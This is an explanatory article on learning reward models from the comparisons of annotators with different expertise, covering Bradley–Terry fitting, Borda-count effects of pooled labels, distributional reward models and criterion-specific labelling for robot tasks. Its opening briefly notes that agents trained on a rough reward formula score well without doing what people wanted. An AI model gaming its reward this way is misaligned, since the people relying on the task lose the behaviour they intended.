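# Learning rewards for agents from annotators with different expertise

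## How agents learn rewards from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a program that returns a number, the reward, after every action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. That program is often hard to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear what formula over a robot's sensor readings would capture either task, and an agent trained on a rough formula often scores well without doing what anyone wanted. People who could not write the formula can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

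Annotators, the people who make the comparisons, usually differ in what they know, but most methods treat their answers as if they came from one person. Suppose a robot places a part in a fixture quickly but strains its gripper in attempt X, and places it slowly and gently in attempt Y. Operators, who judge task success, prefer X because the part is in place sooner. An engineer, who judges wear, prefers Y. Neither answer is a mistake, so a system that learns from both has to handle the conflict. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method with a similar division of labour between annotators.

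### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines its next action from what it observes. Running the policy produces a record of observations and actions, and a short stretch of that record is called a trajectory segment. Christiano and colleagues showed annotators two segments at a time, as video clips of one to two seconds. Annotators chose the better clip, declared a tie, or said they could not tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each remaining comparison gives a preference label, which records the two segments and which one the annotator judged better. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment.

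A second network, the reward model, takes an observation and an action and returns a score. Training then goes round in a loop:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from them, and an annotator labels each pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its scores reproduce the labels collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm retrains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as possible.

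In the 2017 experiments, annotators saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. This works only if annotators keep comparing new behaviour as the policy changes. In a test with computer-generated labels, the same researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that an error in the learned reward also changes the policy, which then produces the segments that annotators see next.

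### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(X over Y) = σ(R(X) − R(Y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here R(X) is the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of segment X, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

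Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model scores attempt X at 2 and attempt Y at 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labels in 100 will favour X. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such predictions fit the labels. For one label it is

loss = −[μ log P(X over Y) + (1 − μ) log P(Y over X)]

with μ equal to 1 if the annotator chose X, 0 if the annotator chose Y, and one half for a tie. An operator's label for X costs −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The engineer's label for Y costs −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training adds up the losses over all labels and changes the reward model to make the total smaller. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is simply P(X over Y) − μ, so at this point the operator's label pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27 and the engineer's pushes them together with a force of 0.73. Labels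 that the model predicted badly move it most.

The formula depends only on the difference between two segments' scores. Adding 10 to every segment's score changes no prediction, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's output to a fixed average and spread before training a policy on it.

The model also makes several assumptions about the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number per option determines them, the probability depends only on the difference between two such numbers, and labels are independent across pairs and unaffected by who gave them. The robot example violates at least the assumptions that one number per option is enough and that it doesn't matter who gave the label. A single annotator can also violate transitivity. *From RLHF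 to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cyclic preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. For example, an annotator might prefer attempt X to Y because X is faster, Y to Z because Y is gentler, and Z to X because Z puts the part down straighter. No set of scores for X, Y and Z fits all three choices.

### The rationality coefficient

People differ in how closely their answers follow the rewards, and one extra number in the formula allows for that:

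P(X over Y) = σ(β(R(X) − R(Y)))

This number, β, is called the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the annotator answers at random. As β grows, the probability that the annotator picks the segment with the higher reward approaches 1, however small the gap. For the reward difference of 1 above, that probability is 0.55 at β = 0.2, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. The name can mislead, since a low β may only mean that the annotator could not see what mattered.

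The probability of a label depends on β and the reward R only through their product, so doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change any predictions. An annotator's β is therefore meaningful only when the scale of the reward is fixed, or when compared with the β of another annotator who judges by the same reward.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and ask whether this does harm. In simulated grid worlds, it did when people were noisier than assumed, while assuming too much noise did far less harm. The formula shows why. Suppose the true reward puts X ahead by 1 and the annotator picks Y by mistake. With an assumed β of 1, the true reward still gives that label a probability of 0.27. With an assumed β of 5, the probability is 0.007, and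 the fit will move away from the true reward to explain the mistake. If the annotator never errs, the true reward remains a best fit whatever β the designer assumed. Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made awkward to give, but participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, so estimating β could improve little there. For comparisons, the case for estimating β therefore rests mostly on the simulations.

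This formula doesn't account well for accidental errors. Under the formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but a tired person can press the wrong key even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 no matter how far apart the scores are.

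A noisy annotator's mistakes can show how much better one segment is than another. If the annotator errs more often on close pairs than on distant ones, their error rate indicates the size of the gap. An annotator with infinite β always picks the better segment, so their choices don't show the margin. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses the information in these errors to choose which annotator to ask.

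*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β vary with the pair of segments as well as with the annotator, so an engineer can judge some situations well and others poorly. The paper defines expertise as the ability to judge a trajectory reliably according to one's own underlying preferences, but its formula has a single reward function R that all annotators share. Under that formula, an engineer who judged wear with perfect consistency would count as an unreliable judge of task success.

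### History

Researchers had trained agents on human rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems or with features designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human labels, which took three to five seconds each, performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, agents trained on human labels often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer computer-generated labels. The researchers listed several possible causes, including inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run.

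The instructions left those contractors little room to differ over criteria. For a simulated one-legged hopper, they were to prioritise movement to the right and use height to break ties. They were to judge only events they saw in the clip. The original tasks also penalised large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, which are the engineer's only concern in the robot example. The researchers removed this penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque directly.

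*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels needed with two changes to the loop. Before requesting any labels, the agent explores on its own, earning an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show more than random movement. Whenever the reward model changes, the system also recomputes the rewards of all stored experience, so it can safely reuse old data. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. The labels in these benchmarks came from a scripted annotator, a program that compares clips by a known reward. The researchers themselves gave the labels in a few demonstrations, such as teaching a backflip with 50 queries.

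Learning from a scripted annotator that never errs is easy, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests methods on scripted annotators with flaws. One follows the formula above with β = 1, one flips 10% of its labels, and one gives more weight to the end of the clip. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or declare ties when the rewards are close. Both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did badly once labels could be wrong. *Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that tests with scripted annotators can mislead, and reports that on some easy tasks older methods scored better with them than with human annotators. Another limit is that every B-Pref annotator starts from the same true reward, so the benchmark covers annotators who make errors but not annotators who care about different things.

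PEBBLE remains a common base for new methods, including Hosseini and colleagues', and *SENIOR* (2025) used the same kind of loop on six simulated and four real-world robot tasks. Much recent work, though, aims to reduce the number of people needed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and describes human judgment as the closest to what the task is meant to achieve, but costly. Human judgment is therefore now used largely to train cheaper automatic judges. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories. They constructed the comparisons without further human labelling, ranking successful demonstrations above failed attempts and videos running forwards above ones that partly rewind. Such comparisons would not separate attempts X and Y, which both end with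 the part in place, so the reward would not account for wear.

### How annotators differ

When one annotator prefers X and another prefers Y, they may have judged different criteria, as the operator and the engineer did. Both labels are then correct, and the remedy is to record the criterion behind each label and learn a separate reward for each criterion. Asking only which attempt is better overall loses that information. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object that it combines competing notions of quality into one ambiguous signal.

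Differences in accuracy need a different approach. Suppose two engineers both judge which of two attempts wears the gripper more, one with access to the gripper's force readings and the other with only the video. The question has one correct answer, and the second engineer will be wrong more often. A single reward for wear is therefore appropriate, and the learning method should estimate each engineer's reliability and weight their labels accordingly.

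Annotators can also agree on the facts but value them differently. A production manager with a late order and a maintenance manager with a tight budget may both accept that X saves ten seconds and shortens the gripper's life, and still choose differently. Estimating each annotator's reliability can't settle this disagreement. Someone has to decide on the trade-off, or the system has to offer several policies and let people choose.

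The best counts of how often annotators disagree for reasons other than error come from text. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of comparisons between chatbot answers, in which several people had labelled every pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in the first collection and 24% in the second. Robot tasks may well look different, since judging whether a robot dropped a part depends less on taste than judging whether a paragraph is too long.

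A label does not record why an annotator chose it, and the causes of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who share the same values but interpret a word like "helpful" differently, so they appear to disagree about values. It recommends replacing broad criteria with narrower, more concrete ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also lists ambiguity and interpretation as sources of disagreement, along with plural values and noise.

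### Keeping several rewards apart

A reward vector is a list of rewards, one for each criterion or annotator, kept separate instead of summed. If attempt X scores 0.9 on task success and 0.2 on sparing the gripper, its reward vector is (0.9, 0.2). Suppose attempt Y's reward vector is (0.6, 0.8).

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single number, and scalarization is any rule that produces one from a reward vector. The most common rule is a weighted sum. Y scores higher than X with equal weights (0.70 to 0.55), but X scores higher when task success gets a weight of 0.8 (0.76 to 0.64). They tie when task success gets two thirds of the weight.

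The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. Both attempts are on it. A third attempt at (0.5, 0.7) would not be, because Y scores higher on both criteria. The operator and the engineer could agree to discard it without first agreeing on how to weight the criteria.

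## What a single reward model learns from mixed labels

Most systems use a pooled reward model, a single model fitted to everyone's labels, and few build a reward vector. The pooled model still ranks the options, but its ranking depends partly on factors nobody chose deliberately, such as how many labels each annotator supplied and which attempts the system paired.

### The number of labels acts as a weight

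Suppose the operators and the engineer compare fast, rough attempts like X with slow, gentle attempts like Y, and the reward model gives each kind a single score. The operators supply 900 labels, 90% of which favor the fast attempt, and the engineer supplies 100, 95% of which favor the slow one.

| | Labels | For X | For Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Engineer | 100 | 5 | 95 |
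| Pooled | 1,000 | 815 | 185 |

The reward model receives only the bottom row. Each label contributes P(X over Y) − μ to the slope of the loss, so the slope over the whole dataset is 1,000 × P(X over Y) − 815. Training settles where the slope is zero, at P(X over Y) = 0.815. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.815/0.185), or about 1.48, in favour of X.

Nobody in the example holds that view. The operators' labels alone would give a gap of 2.20 in favour of X, and the engineer's alone a gap of 2.94 in favour of Y. An agent trained on the pooled reward learns to produce X every time, not in 81.5% of its attempts, because X scores higher. Including the engineer's labels narrows the gap but doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

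If the engineer supplies a share s of the labels, the pooled chance of preferring X is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.05s. This falls below one half only when s exceeds 0.47, so with 900 operator labels, the engineer would have to give more than 800. The engineer's share of the labels acts as an unstated weight on wear, and it probably reflects the cost of an engineer's time more than the importance of the gripper. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same happens when developers merge whole datasets, because each source's weight in training equals its share of the examples. In that study, fine-tuning a reward model on one of five public preference datasets lowered its accuracy on others, which shows that the sources conflicted.

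The strength of an annotator's preference has little effect on the learned reward. If the engineer thought that one more attempt like X would break the gripper and chose Y every time, the pooled chance of choosing X would drop from 0.815 to 0.81 and the reward gap from 1.48 to 1.45, because each of the engineer's hundred labels still counts as one vote.

### The Borda count

With two options, the pooled model can match the vote exactly. With more, it has to fit many different vote shares with only one score per option, and some of them won't fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they had in mind. When there is hidden context, they proved, standard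 preference learning ranks options by their Borda count:

B(a) = the average, over all options b, of P(a over b)

Here P(a over b) is the share of labels comparing a and b that favour a, and an option compared with itself counts as one half. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. Under his rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate.

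The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score. It goes as follows:

1. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every option's score. For each option, the win rates that the model predicts against all the others must therefore add up to the same total as the actual win rates.
2. Suppose option a has a higher Borda count than option b, but the model scores a no higher than b.
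3. The logistic function is increasing, so the model predicts that a does no better than b against every other option, and that a wins at most half of its comparisons with b.
4. The predicted total for a is then no higher than the predicted total for b. By step 1 the actual totals must have the same order, which contradicts the assumption that a has the higher Borda count.

The theorem covers only the order of the scores. It also describes an ideal case, since a neural network trained on a few hundred labels must estimate most win rates from similar pairs.

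### A case where the best option loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. It could describe three ways of placing a part, judged by three groups of annotators who always pick the option that is worth more to them:

| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

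A has by far the highest average value and wins its direct votes against B and C with 60% each. But B beats C with 90%, which gives B the highest Borda count. B's count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60, while A's is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57, and C's is 0.33. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these vote shares also puts B first, with scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

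Without C, the pooled model would rank A first, so including an option that almost nobody wants changes the order of the other two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third option's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data does not help. This matters for agents because the policy produces the segments that annotators label. As the agent learns, the mix of segments changes, so the pooled ranking can change even if no annotator's preferences have.

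Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives annotators who understand it a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

Borda count scores an option by where each voter ranks it, not by how strongly they prefer it, so it tends to favour compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that the typical winner is an option no group strongly objects to, while the typical loser divides people. A designer may want a compromise, but Shirali and colleagues give an example where it is less attractive. One type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary comes first even though it has the lowest average reward of the three.

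Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average value from the same labels. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their labels look identical. Doing better requires some information about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues found that very little can be enough for an approximate correction, which is possible if each label comes with one other label by the same person.

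*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the option that pooled training selects. For values between 0 and 1 and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model with rationality coefficient β, the bound is about 1.2 at β = 1 and 6.4 at β = 5. Pooling is thus safer with noisier annotators, whose errors carry some information about how much they care. At β = 5, no method that receives one label per person can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5 when there are many options. The bounds for pooling hold only if the two options in each pair are drawn independently. If particular options tend to be paired with each other, the ratio can grow without limit.

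All of these comparisons use the average as the standard, which is open to dispute. Adding up people's values assumes a common scale, and preference labels don't provide one. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, keeps the pooled labels but changes what the model learns. For each option, it estimates a range of rewards. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs a mean m and a spread s, and predicts

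P(a over b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If annotators agree about most options but split over one, the model can fit the split by giving that option a large spread. The spread stands for disagreement, so it does not vanish as more data comes in. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward values.

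To test whether this detects mixed criteria, the researchers used a public collection of chatbot comparisons in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a model could guess the criterion from the prompt, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which means many of the labels did not come from people. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time.

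They then computed r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from the options themselves rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the mixture without being given any information about it. But a single r² value is hard to interpret, because the categorical version gave the same 0.53 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.41 on the combined data. A designer who had only the pooled labels would have no other value to compare theirs with.

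The researchers also tested how the mixture affects a reward model's judgments. They took 187 prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons as well.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
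|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled, categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Pooled, categorical, by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model is a compromise that scores the harmful reply higher on a quarter of the prompts. Learning a distribution helped once the researchers ranked replies by the bottom of the distribution instead of the mean. This penalises replies that do badly on one of the criteria. A robot designer could use the same rule to avoid attempts that are fast but hard on the gripper.

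A large spread marks an option as disputed but doesn't show who objects or why, and careless labelling can also produce one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a designer could instead train separate models for the two criteria and combine them explicitly, if the dataset records which criterion each label reflects.

### Experiments with conflicting labels

Mixed labels harm agents most clearly when scripted annotators have opposed goals. In the four simulated tasks that Adikari and colleagues used, an agent trained on the pooled labels of two such annotators made no progress.

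In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco (2024) varied the amount of conflict in the labels for three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. A scripted annotator compared 500 pairs of segments in each of the first two tasks and 700 in the walking task, reversing each preference with a probability of 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each result is an average over three training runs. Páez Franco also compared choosing pairs at random with choosing those on which three reward networks disagreed most.

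Reversing 25% of the preferences made the agent significantly worse in every case except the pendulum with pairs chosen by disagreement, where the difference from the agent trained on clean labels was not significant (p = 0.476). Reversing 40% or more made every agent significantly worse. With clean labels, choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random, with final scores on the landing task of −989 and −2,210 respectively. With conflicting labels, choosing by disagreement worked worse, and scores fell as low as −30,000, compared with −18,000 for random choice.

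The design doesn't really support Páez Franco's reading of these results as evidence about diverse annotators, because all the labels start from one true reward, the reversals are random, and no annotator judges by a second criterion. In theory, this kind of noise shouldn't change the ranking. If an annotator prefers one segment 90% of the time, reversing a quarter of the preferences lowers that to 70%, and reversing 40% lowers it to 58%. As long as fewer than half are reversed, every win rate moves towards one half but stays on the same side, and the Borda order remains the same. The thesis therefore measures how quickly a budget of 500 to 700 labels becomes too small as noise increases. With only three runs per setting, the low p-values are also weak evidence about what further runs would show.

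The most relevant agent study with human annotators is *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025). It used recordings of 50 people who each watched an agent learn three video-game-like tasks and rated its behaviour continuously for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen turned the ratings into preference labels by comparing moments within the same five seconds, since people's standards drifted over a session. They then compared two ways of using all 50 people's labels. The first pooled the labels to train a single reward model. The second trained a reward model for each person, had the 50 models vote on every pair, and trained a final model on the vote shares. The pooled model did better on bowling, the simplest task. Voting did better on a treasure hunt and on hide-and-seek, where it also beat a reward handwritten by experts. Ji and Chen attribute the difference to conflicting labels on similar behaviour.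 Everyone was rating the same task, so the study shows that pooling can hurt performance even when annotators have no opposing goals.

Evidence from language models suggests that pooled training also hides disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the chatbot comparisons discussed above. One model, trained to predict combined ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, and 0.86 apart when most called it a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on disputed pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual label instead did not solve the problem. The gaps on disputed pairs were larger than the Bradley–Terry calculation would suggest, since an evenly split vote should produce a gap of zero. A likely reason is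 that each pair has only a few labels, so the network relies on what it has learned from other pairs. Reward models that predict a distribution were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When pooling works well

Pooling needs only one network, with no record of who gave which label and no decision about how to weight people. It also has a sound theoretical basis when annotators share a criterion. Suppose several engineers judge wear by the same reward R and differ only in their rationality coefficients. Each engineer's chance of preferring one attempt to another rises with the difference in R, or stays at one half if the engineer is guessing. If at least one engineer is not guessing, the average chance rises too, so the Borda order matches the order of R. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a related result for annotators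 with different values. The pooled model ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option.

In such cases, training a separate model for each annotator wastes data. Suppose ten engineers each label the same kind of pair 50 times and are right 70% of the time. An estimate of that rate from one engineer's labels has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Pooling all 500 labels reduces the error to about 2 points.

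Random error is common enough for this to matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined two datasets in which people rated chatbot answers, and measured how often an annotator's scores on similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator's scores differed by that much on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts in one dataset and about a third in the other. Some apparent disagreement between people is therefore inconsistency within each person, and combining many people's judgments reduces it. In Ji and Chen's study, voting among all 50 people worked about as well as voting among the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, although agents trained on one person's feedback did better when that person was one of the 15.

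Even when annotators share a criterion, a pooled model can rank attempts wrongly if some are harder to judge than others. Suppose three attempts cause light, moderate and heavy wear. Annotators can tell moderate from heavy 90% of the time, but the arm blocks the camera in the light-wear attempt, so they guess in any comparison that includes it. That attempt wins half of its comparisons and has a Borda count of 0.50. The moderate attempt has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63, so the pooled model ranks it first. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the mistake, but an engineer with access to the force readings could correct it.

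## Asking annotators about one criterion at a time

An engineer's labels can correct a wrong ranking for wear only if the system knows that they are about wear. The simplest way to ensure this is to name the criterion in the question. Instead of asking which attempt is better, the system asks which attempt strained the gripper less, and it stores the criterion together with the answer. For attempts X and Y, the records might look like this:

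| Pair | Annotator | Criterion | Better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Operator 1 | Task success | X |
| X, Y | Operator 2 | Task success | X |
| X, Y | Operator 2 | Wear | Cannot tell |
| X, Y | Engineer 1 | Task success | Equal |
| X, Y | Engineer 1 | Wear | Y |

Each label now affects only the reward for its own criterion. In the earlier example, the operators' gap of 2.20 for X and the engineer's gap of 2.94 for Y would stay separate, and another thousand operator labels would not change the gap on wear. That gap is larger only because the engineer's answers were more one-sided, so the sizes of the gaps don't show which criterion matters more.

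The record needs the annotator's name so that someone can later check whether one engineer is less reliable than another. It should also distinguish "equal" from "cannot tell". Suppose ten engineers compare X and Y on wear, and four choose Y while six call the two equal. Counting each tie as half a vote gives Y 70% of the vote and a reward gap of 0.85. If the system drops the ties, only the four votes for Y remain, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Dropping "cannot tell" answers doesn't distort the gap this way, because they contain no information about wear.

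### Fixed lists of criteria

Some earlier work on separate labels concerned chatbots. For Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022, annotators chose the best of several replies and, as a separate task, judged whether a reply broke one particular rule. In 2023, Wu and colleagues' Fine-Grained RLHF trained several reward models for a language model, each for a different category of error, and Safe RLHF collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm.

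Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, similarly asked annotators to watch two four-second clips of a simulated two-legged walker and compare them on five attributes: speed, stride, preference for the left or right leg, torso height, and resemblance to human movement. The system stored one answer per attribute for each of 4,000 pairs. The project's roughly 100 crowd workers had no experience with reinforcement learning or robotics.

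The labels become a policy in four steps:

1. A network learns to rate each segment from 0 to 1 on every attribute. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to each attribute separately, and training adds up the five losses.
2. The designer sets a target, such as 1.0 for speed and human resemblance and 0.5 for the rest.
3. Given any two segments, the system prefers the one whose five ratings lie closer to the target.
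4. A second reward model learns from these generated preferences, and the policy trains on its scores.

No annotator states an overall preference. The target for an attribute doesn't have to be its maximum, which suits attributes like torso height, where more is not always better.

Policies trained for a faster walk, a longer stride or a higher torso moved towards those targets. A single policy also changed its speed and height when the researchers changed the target every 200 steps. In a blind test, five people watched three videos of the walker. All five identified the one with the highest target for human resemblance, and four identified the one with the lowest. Yuan and colleagues did not compare these policies with one trained on overall preferences, so the experiment shows that separate labels can steer an agent, but not that they work better than pooled ones.

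### Criteria in the annotators' own words

A fixed list of criteria covers only what its designer foresaw. Torne and colleagues propose Freeform Preference Learning, in which annotators can name the criteria themselves. They watch two complete attempts at a task side by side, write down a criterion such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better attempt on that criterion or mark the two as equal. The system discards ties.

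One reward model scores all the criteria. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, and its input is the video frames and a question naming the criterion to score. Annotators often use different words for the same idea, such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient", and a model already trained on language can learn from all of their labels together. Separate models for each criterion would each learn from only a fraction of the labels.

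For a pair of attempts with labels on several criteria, the loss is

loss = −Σₖ log σ(sₖ [R(X | cₖ) − R(Y | cₖ)])

Here cₖ is the text of criterion k, R(X | cₖ) is the score of attempt X on it, and sₖ is 1 if the annotator preferred X on that criterion and −1 if the annotator preferred Y. Suppose the model scores X at 2 and Y at 1 on task success, and X at 1.5 and Y at 1 on sparing the gripper. The loss is 0.31 for a label favoring X on task success and 0.97 for a label favoring Y on sparing the gripper. Each label trains a separate pair of scores, so one model can fit both labels.

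Torne and colleagues put the scores into the policy's instructions, rather than combining them into one reward as is usual. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of criteria, and the system rescales the scores on each criterion to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy then learns to reproduce each attempt's actions when given the task and that attempt's scores. For the running example, an instruction might read "place the part, speed: 1.2, sparing the gripper: −0.9". Poor attempts are useful because the policy learns from them which behaviour goes with low scores. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. Annotators then label the robot's new attempts in another round.

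This leaves the user to choose the scores. If the user asks for scores far above any in the recorded data, the policy gets an instruction unlike any it was trained on. Torne and colleagues list automating the choice as future work.

### Results on robot tasks

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm: laying a table, moving toast to a plate, folding shorts, and putting a cube into a requested bowl. The table gives each method's success rate over 20 runs per task.

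| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Overall preferences, similar number of labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Imitating demonstrations only | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |

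The average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, which uses only a sparse reward that records whether each attempt succeeded. The comparison with a similar number of overall preferences is more informative, because only the question put to annotators changes. On the toast task, policies trained with 1,492 overall labels succeeded 10% of the time, while those trained with 1,477 labels on named criteria succeeded 70% of the time. Torne and colleagues explain that one attempt might pick up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops it. Annotators have no clear way to say which is better overall, so their labels are noisy.

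The cube task somewhat inflates the new method's average lead. A policy that takes only an overall score can't be told directly which of the three bowls to use, so it does about as well as chance. Without that task, the new method averages 73% and the next best 40%, a gap of 33 points. Single results are also uncertain because there were only 20 runs. For example, the new method's 25-point lead over overall preferences on the shorts task is about 1.7 times its standard error.

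In simulation, the advantage of judging criteria separately was less consistent. On a task that required putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them, the new method succeeded 84% of the time and the method using overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers kept the reward model for separate criteria but weighted the training examples by the average of its scores, success fell to 18%. On this task, how the policy used the scores mattered far more than whether annotators had judged the criteria separately.

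The other simulated task tested whether a policy can combine behaviours. A robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations included fast placements only on the left-hand peg. The new method succeeded every time and took about 35% less time than the policy trained on the same number of overall labels. It had apparently learned speed from one peg and applied it to the other. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple task with three training runs.

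To test steering, the researchers asked the same policy to use the left peg, and again it always succeeded. Their detailed results show that policies trained on overall preferences also reached the left peg in 96% or 97% of trials, though more slowly, even though the researchers present this as something the alternatives cannot do. Presumably asking for a low overall score was enough to select the left peg. The cube task is better evidence for steering, since a single score cannot specify which of three bowls to use.

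None of these experiments tests expertise. Annotators chose their own criteria for the toast task, while the researchers fixed the lists for the table and cube tasks in advance. The paper describes the criteria for the shorts task as both freely chosen and fixed in advance. The researchers didn't reserve any criterion for experts, and viewers could judge nearly everything on the lists from the video. If "wear" had been a criterion, the reward model would have learned what the viewers thought wear looked like.

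### Criteria written by experts

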